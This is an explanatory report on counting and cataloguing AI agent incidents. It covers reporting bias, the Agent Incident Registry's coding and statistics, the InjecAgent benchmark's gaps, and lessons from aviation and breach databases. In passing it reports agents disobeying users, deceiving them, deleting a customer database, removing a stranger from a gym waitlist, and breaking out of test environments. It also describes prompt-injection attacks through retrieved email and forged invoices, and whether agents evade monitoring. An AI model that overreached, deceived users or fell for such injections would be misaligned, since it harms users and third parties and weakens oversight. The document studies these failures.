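The chance that a failure gets recorded can rise or fall over time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how insurers could cover AI agents, describe two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. When AI attracts more public attention, people report more incidents, so the count rises along with use even if nothing else changes. As AI becomes routine, each incident is less interesting and people report a smaller share of them. They suspect the second effect is much stronger.

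They also tried to measure AI incidents per unit of use, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. Their index of incidents averages four sources: the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, such as those on banned accounts and reported content. Their index of use combines user numbers, messages, computing volume and company spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents rose about 3.8 times and use about 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. The rate still fell in almost every version of the calculation that left out one or two sources.

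Trout and colleagues read this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable, but their own suspicion that routine failures are less likely to be recorded weakens the argument. The 80% fall reflects changes in both the failure rate and the chance that a failure is recorded. If that chance halved over the two years, the failure rate fell by about 60%. If it dropped to a fifth, the failure rate did not improve. Some biases work the other way, since the company figures include misuse that the companies prevented. The researchers acknowledge that three yearly data points and such mixed sources support only a tentative conclusion. Several of them, including Trout, work for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in agents appearing insurable.

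The X study suggests that agents are getting worse and the insurance study suggests that AI is getting better, but the failure rate could be unchanged in both. A 2.9-fold growth in use over four months would explain the X figures, and a steep fall in reporting over two years would explain the insurance figures. The OECD says on its monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though elsewhere it calls that share stable. A fall could mean that incidents have become routine, or only that there is more AI news in general.

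Novelty probably raised the X count in the winter of 2025–26, when many developers saw an agent disobey them for the first time. People may post less once they have seen it many times. The later figures do not show steady growth. The think tank now runs the monitoring as the Loss of Control Observatory. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. Most came from software developers. In one of the newer cases, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class in Australia so that its user could have the place.

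The July count that made headlines, "more than 300", was double June's but about the same as the 319 that the study counted in the 32 days to March 12. If the method stayed the same, the count must have fallen by about half by June and then recovered. A Russian report, *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026), gives the think tank's view that the latest two months had the highest frequency so far. That is hard to reconcile with the March figure unless the Observatory has changed how it counts. Hugging Face and OpenAI also disclosed their incident in July, which gave users a new reason to notice and post about disobedient agents.

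The AI Incident Database grew much more slowly over roughly the same period. Atherton (2025) lists 101 new IDs for August to October 2025, and Atherton's list for May to July 2026 has 148, about 1.5 times as many. The monthly count on X rose more than 4.5-fold between the study's first month and July. The database covers all kinds of AI harm, and its growth depends on how many submissions its few editors can process, so the two growth rates could differ this much even if agents had behaved the same throughout.

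## The Agent Incident Registry: a catalogue built from public records

In September 2026 Kumar and colleagues described the Agent Incident Registry, which collects agent failures of all kinds from public records. It covers only agents, whereas the AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI harm. The study of posts on X is limited to agents that seem to disobey or deceive. Enkrypt AI, the security company that hosts the registry, promotes it on the *Agent Incident Registry* website as "CVE for agent incidents." Each event has a permanent number, such as AIR-2025-0061 for the Replit deletion.

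### From 602 leads to 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 channels, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, court and regulatory filings, the press, academic papers and security firms' threat reports. According to Enkrypt AI, they gathered leads by type of source, never by type of attack. This was sensible, because searching for a particular attack, such as prompt injection, would have skewed the catalogue toward it.

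The search produced 602 candidates, many of them duplicates. The team looked for candidates that shared an identifier, source or quotation, had the same vendor and date, or had similar titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

Each record must cite at least one web page the team could retrieve and quote a sentence from it word for word. The team preferred pages by the vendor, the researcher, a court or a regulator. When the original was unavailable, they accepted a secondary report and marked the record as medium confidence (30 of the 487 records). They set aside another 52 leads that had no retrievable source and left them out of all statistics. This rule excludes rumours, but also true stories whose only trace was a post the user later deleted.

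Kumar and colleagues do not estimate the total number of incidents, because an estimate based on the duplicates would be too low. Biologists use a similar method to count the fish in a lake, marking the ones they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If two search channels each found 100 incidents at random and 20 were in both, the total would be about 100 × 100 / 20 = 500. But the channels are not random samples. Journalists read vulnerability advisories and database editors read journalists, so the overlap is too large, which lowers the estimate. The channels also cannot contain incidents that nobody disclosed.

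The records also differ in scope. One record can cover a single event, a whole attack campaign, a coordinated advisory or one vulnerability. A demonstration that led to more than 30,000 downloads counts as one record, and so does one developer's lost database.

### How the curators code a record

Three codes matter most. The *route of disclosure* is the way in which the event surfaced:

- *In the wild*: someone observed a real attack or attempted attack.
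- *Safety failure*: no attacker triggered the event. This is the registry's term for a no-adversary failure.
- *Responsible disclosure*: a researcher reported a vulnerability or a concrete threat in a released product.
- *Research demonstration*: researchers showed that something could happen.

The *causal role* describes who acted. In 380 records the agent acted, in 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on what the system had produced, and in two someone only elicited a response from it. The *outcome* indicates whether harm occurred.

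The table applies these codes to the bicycle parts wholesaler's invoice agent.

| What happens | Route | Who acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays 40 reminders, and two suppliers cannot return the money | Safety failure | Agent | Realized |
| A bank clerk stops the batch | Safety failure | Agent | Not realized |
| The agent recommends the payments, and the bookkeeper makes them | Safety failure | Person, on the agent's output | Realized |
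| A researcher tricks a test copy with a forged reminder and publishes a paper | Research demonstration | Agent | Demonstrated |
| The researcher reports the trick to the vendor, which fixes the flaw | Responsible disclosure | Agent | Demonstrated |
| A criminal sends a forged reminder and gets paid | In the wild | Agent | Realized |

The registry has separate codes for route and outcome because a real attack can fail and an experiment can hurt people. One research demonstration ran code on the machines of 16 users who had not agreed to take part, so the curators coded its outcome as realized.

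Some of these decisions are debatable. The curators coded another demonstration as realized because 11,908 exposed credentials worked and the affected companies had to revoke or replace them. EchoLeak counts as demonstrated, although Microsoft also had to fix its service. The boundary between realized and demonstrated has little effect on the totals, since only five vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations count as realized.

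### Why the overall share of harm means little

Across the full catalogue, 184 of 487 records (38%) involve realized harm. The share differs enormously between the routes.

| Route of disclosure | Records | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure (no adversary) | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
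| **All** | **487** | **184** | **38%** |

The overall share of records with realized harm is an average of very high and very low shares, so it depends mainly on how many records come from each route and can change even when agents are equally dangerous. If security researchers had published twice as many vulnerability disclosures of the same kind, the catalogue would have 398 of them, four with realized harm, and the overall share would be 186 of 686, or 27%. If users had instead reported twice as many accidents, the share would have risen to 271 of 579, or 47%.

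The share of cases with realized harm within each route is also a poor measure of danger. Researchers usually report a vulnerability before anyone has exploited it, so few disclosures involve realized harm. Accidents usually become public because somebody lost something. The 95% share for safety failures therefore mostly reflects how seldom people publish accidents that did no damage.

The share of records that involve realized harm also depends on which systems are included. Kumar and colleagues base most of their analysis on 336 records in which a system built on generative AI acted, and 81 of these (24%) involve realized harm. The full catalogue also includes 44 records about physical autonomous systems that use other kinds of AI, and 43 of those involve realized harm.

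### Harm and autonomy

In the main sample, the share of records with realized harm rises with the agent's autonomy, which the curators grade on four levels. EchoLeak involved an *assistant*, because Copilot fetched the malicious email while answering a user's request. An *approval-gated copilot* requires a person to confirm consequential actions. The Replit agent was *semi-autonomous*, because it issued several consequential commands without separate approval while working on a task from its user. A social media bot that kept choosing and publishing posts by itself was *fully autonomous*.

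| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Realized harm | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 40 (24%) | 32 (54%) |
| In the wild or safety failure | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 52 (31%) | 33 (56%) |

The rise in harm with autonomy closely follows a change in where the records come from, as the nearly identical bottom two rows show. Records about assistants come mostly from researchers who found a flaw, while records about fully autonomous agents come mostly from real attacks and accidents. The rise therefore may not mean that autonomy makes agents more harmful.

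Comparisons between records from the same route give mixed results. Among safety failures, 16 of 17 semi-autonomous cases caused harm, compared with 13 of 16 fully autonomous ones. Among events in the wild, 24 of 35 semi-autonomous cases caused harm, compared with all 17 fully autonomous ones.

Kumar and colleagues also standardised the shares for the full catalogue, which means giving every autonomy level the same mix of routes:

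standardised share = sum over the four routes of (route's share of the catalogue × share of harm in that route at this autonomy level)

The results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from least to most autonomous, so the steep rise disappears. These figures are fragile too. In the main sample, for example, only one approval-gated record comes from the wild and only one is a safety failure. Both involved harm, so the harm rate in each of those categories is 100%, based on a single case.

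The approval-gated column is also hard to interpret because the curators code the authority the agent exercised in the event, not what the vendor advertises. Amazon's Kiro asks for permission by default, but if someone had configured it to act without asking, its outage would count as semi-autonomous or higher. The column therefore excludes failures where someone switched off the approval step, and accidents that an approval step prevents usually leave no public record, so the column would look much the same whether approval steps prevented nearly all accidents or only a few.

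Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, since nobody is there to stop a mistake. To measure the effect, researchers would need either the number of tasks agents carried out at each level of autonomy, or an experiment in which the same agent does the same tasks with and without an approval step.

### Ten websites

One security blog supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main sample. All 75 report vulnerabilities, and none involves realized harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%, so the blog's reporting makes agents look less harmful in the catalogue than they otherwise would.

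The ten largest source sites supplied 170 records, just over half of the sample, and 14 of those involve realized harm. Of the other 166 records, 67 involve realized harm, or 40%. The 40% is not a better estimate than the full sample's 24%, because the excluded records describe real vulnerabilities and there is no correct ratio of vulnerabilities to accidents that the catalogue should match.

Because many records come from a few sites, the usual margin of error is also too narrow. The standard 95% interval around the 24% runs from 20% to 29%, but it treats every record as an independent observation. Kumar and colleagues therefore also recalculated the share 10,000 times, each time drawing whole websites at random and keeping each site's records together. The interval widened to between 15% and 38%, largely because a draw might include the big blog twice or leave it out. This range still doesn't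 account for unpublished incidents, or for records from different sites that may come from the same campaign or research team.

The evidence also tends to be weaker for realized harms than for vulnerabilities. In the main sample, 11 of the 22 medium-confidence records involve realized harm, compared with 70 of the 314 high-confidence ones (22%). This is probably partly because researchers write up the flaws they find, while the public often learns of a victim's loss from a journalist. A stricter evidence rule would have removed a larger share of the realized harms than of the other records.

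### What the curators could not find out

The registry has fields for several facts that the AI Incident Database does not record in a standard form. Many of these fields are nearly empty:

| Field | What the curators found |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent had access to | Unknown in all 487 records |
| Whether a safeguard held | Unknown in 390 records (80%) |
| How the event was triggered | 113 records in a leftover category, "other" |
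| Agent's authority, whether the damage was reversible, size of the financial loss | Too rarely known to analyse |

The registry reliably records whether an attacker was involved, which someone searching the AI Incident Database would have to work out from the articles. But it is no more useful than that database to a researcher who wants to know whether spending limits prevent losses like the wholesaler's. The curators could require a field for tool access, but they could not fill it from press reports and blog posts.

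When a record doesn't mention a safeguard, Kumar and colleagues treat its presence as unknown, not as absent. They also draw no conclusions about safeguards from the other 97 records, because people seldom report a safeguard that worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter faces 10,000 malicious emails and stops 9,900. Victims and researchers publish 50 of the 100 that got through, and the vendor publishes five of the blocked ones as a success story. The filter would have failed in 50 of the catalogue's 55 cases, or 91%, although its true failure rate is 1%.

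### Who searched and who coded

The team searched in English, and some events from other countries are in the registry only because the AI Incident Database had an English summary of them. The records have no field for language or country, so nobody can measure how much is missing.

One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records with those labels visible. This catches slips and omissions, but it cannot show whether two people working separately would choose the same labels, because a reviewer who has already read "fully autonomous" is likely to accept it unless it is plainly wrong. The X study had two experts score posts, so the researchers could at least measure their agreement. For the registry, a second team could label a random sample of perhaps 50 records without seeing the existing labels.

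The curators flagged 113 records in which it was debatable who had acted. Of the 380 records in which they decided the agent had acted, 33% involve realized harm. That share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%, depending on how the doubtful cases are settled.

Software rules also assigned some of the labels. The registry links its records to a list of ten agent risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. Of the 451 records the list applies to, 175 have only rule-based labels. A record can have several labels and has about two on average. For these reasons, Kumar and colleagues warn against using the totals to rank risks. Enkrypt AI is less careful on its website, where it tells researchers they can use the data to measure trends and that a claim about the most common type of attack becomes "a query, not an opinion". A query would return the most common type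 among published records, which might only be the type that security bloggers look for most.

The registry's team works for Anaconda, a software company. On August 4, 2026, a month before the team froze the data, Anaconda (2026) announced that it had bought Enkrypt AI, which sells security and compliance tools for AI. A company that sells protection for agents benefits when agents look dangerous. The paper discloses this conflict of interest and describes a planned correction process, independent of Anaconda, that was not yet running. The team's most important decision works against the company's interest, because it kept demonstrations, nearly 300 of the 487 records, out of the count of harms. The conflict could matter more in the choice of what to search for, which outsiders can check only by running their own searches.

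### Finding the gaps in a test

The registry is more useful for checking what safety tests cover. Kumar and colleagues show this with InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injections that reach the agent through material it retrieves, as EchoLeak's did. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with each of 62 attacks, which gives 1,054 test cases.

The team coded the InjecAgent test cases as if they were registry records. They matched each user tool to the kind of product it most resembles, which put 434 cases under office assistants, 434 under browser agents and 186 under coding agents. The other nine kinds of system in the registry, such as consumer chatbots and groups of cooperating agents, had none. These counts depend on the matching, because InjecAgent runs every case in the same generic test program.

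The other finding doesn't depend on such a judgement. All 1,054 InjecAgent test cases have an attacker, while the registry contains 92 failures without one. The agent itself acted in 82 of those, and 77 of the 82 caused real harm, such as when agents ran destructive commands or published something nobody had asked them to publish. An agent that passes every InjecAgent test could therefore still delete a customer's database, as Replit's agent did.

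InjecAgent was designed to test injection, so it is reasonable that it tests nothing else. The gap matters when a company treats a good score as evidence that its agent is safe in general. AgentDojo also tests injection, but it includes 97 ordinary tasks without an attack alongside its 629 security cases, so it might detect some accidental damage. AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues examined only InjecAgent in detail, so they have not shown that all agent benchmarks have this gap.

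They suggest filling it with tests that use no hostile input and vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the options for recovery. For the wholesaler's agent, a tester could prepare a folder of 200 documents, including 40 reminders, and run the agent on it many times. The tester could then cut off the top line of each document, add a spending limit, or leave some invoices half paid, and see which changes affect the number of double payments. The tester could also check after each run whether the agent detects any double payments and recalls the money.

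The registry can suggest such scenarios, but its counts are a poor guide to how many tests of each kind to write. It lists more than twice as many vulnerability disclosures as accidents, which reflects who publishes. Kumar and colleagues also use the registry to supply scenarios for their own method of testing agents, so they have a commercial interest in finding that a public benchmark is incomplete, though anyone can verify that finding by reading the benchmark.

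### Warnings from aviation and data breaches

Older collections of incident reports have the same problem, and the people who run them have warned about it for decades. NASA (1996) explained in a newsletter that it could not specify how the voluntary reports in its aviation database relate to all safety incidents, or be certain that the relationship had stayed the same over time. It named two known biases. About 96% of reports came from pilots and only 3% from air traffic controllers, so the database held far more pilot errors than controller errors. NASA also received a disproportionate number of reports about certain altitude and course deviations that computers at the FAA's regional control centres detected automatically. Pilots probably had more reason to seek immunity when they knew a computer had caught them.

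NASA still used the counts as lower bounds. Pilots and others reported 34,404 cases between 1988 and 1994 in which an aircraft overshot its assigned altitude, so at least that many occurred, which can be enough to show that a problem needs attention. This reasoning works only after removing duplicates, as the registry's curators did, and only if the reports are true. In 1994, NASA's 32,272 reports described only 26,413 separate incidents, and NASA states in its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify reports. According to the FAA, flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. The FAA advises against using the reports for distributions or trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

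The registry contains almost no near misses from ordinary use, though these could teach developers a great deal about prevention. Only 5 of its 92 safety failures ended without harm. Aviation's reporting system largely avoids this gap. In 1994, NASA recorded 577 near midair collisions and about three times as many less severe conflicts (1,760) between aircraft in flight. Pilots get limited immunity for reporting a close call, while the owner of an agent that nearly deleted a database gains nothing by publishing the story.

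The *2026 DBIR* (2026), the annual data breach report from the US telecommunications company Verizon, found ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until they pay) in 48% of breaches. In an appendix, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue explains that this is ransomware's share of the breaches that succeeded, were noticed and reached Verizon's contributors, not an organisation's chance of being attacked. The registry's 24% is likewise a share of the agent events that somebody published and the curators found.

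Verizon also treats "unknown" as "unmeasured" and leaves such entries out of its sample sizes. If the registry did the same for tool access, its sample size would be zero.

Verizon picks most cases for the VERIS Community Database, its public collection of disclosed breaches, at random from a queue. It also deliberately adds healthcare breaches and some priority cases, marks them, and publishes figures that users can use to correct for the uneven mix. This correction works because Verizon knows what was in the queue. The registry's users can remove a source site, but they can't correct the mix in the same way because they have no list of all agent failures to compare it with.

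One use of the breach data might transfer to agents. In Verizon's *2024 DBIR* (2024), the security firm HALOCK and the nonprofit Center for Internet Security describe a score they built from about 7,500 records in the public database. The score combines how often a type of equipment appears in breaches with how well an organisation protects it. They call it "expectancy" rather than "probability" because they assume that some incident will happen and estimate only where. The wholesaler could use the registry's records of realized harm in the same way to decide whether to guard first against deleted files or payments to the wrong account. The ranking would still favour the kinds of harm that people report publicly.

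### Other agent catalogues of 2026

At least three other organisations published collections of agent incidents in 2026, and they disagree about basic features of the problem.

Arslan's *AI Agent Vulnerability with 192 Real-life Incidents*, written for a commercial analysis site, reviews cases from March 2016 to May 2026. Safety failures are its largest class, ahead of security exploits. In the registry, safety failures make up 19% of records and vulnerability disclosures 41%. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of safety failure. Arslan's covers cases in which an agent produces or enables harm that its controls should have blocked, which could include deliberate misuse, while the registry's excludes any event that an attacker triggered.

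PointGuard AI, a security vendor, runs a tracker with nearly 80 incidents from 2025 and 2026, according to CIO Influence. More than half date from the first 90 days of 2026, which would be at least four times the daily rate of 2025. But the tracker counts demonstrated vulnerabilities as well as real incidents, so the increase could come from attacks, accidents or researchers starting to look for vulnerabilities.

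METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is narrower, covering 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach and deception. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives breaking out of a test environment as an example of overreach and lying to users as an example of deception.

| Catalogue | Records | What it covers | Largest group |
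|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | Agent events of all kinds, harms and demonstrations coded separately | Vulnerability disclosures |
| Arslan | 192 | Agent failures since 2016 | Safety failures |
| PointGuard AI | Nearly 80 | Security incidents and demonstrated vulnerabilities, counted together | Not reported |
| METR | 44 | Agents deliberately acting against users' intentions | Public documents, mostly from Anthropic |

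METR's collection depends even more heavily on a few publishers than the registry does. Of its 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own tests, two from companies that shared them anonymously, and 24 from public documents. Of those 24, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking companies by number of cases would put Anthropic far ahead of the others, mainly because it describes its models' misbehaviour in enough detail for METR to include it.

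It is unclear how many events the four collections share. Agreement between them would be weak confirmation because they use some of the same sources. Both PointGuard AI and Kumar and colleagues, for example, draw on public vulnerability records and incident databases. Matching the records could still show how much a single search overlooks, for instance if a large share of the 87 harmful accidents in the registry were missing from Arslan's list.

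METR reports that no agent in its 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. A company would have been unlikely to report an agent that had successfully hidden its actions, and METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.
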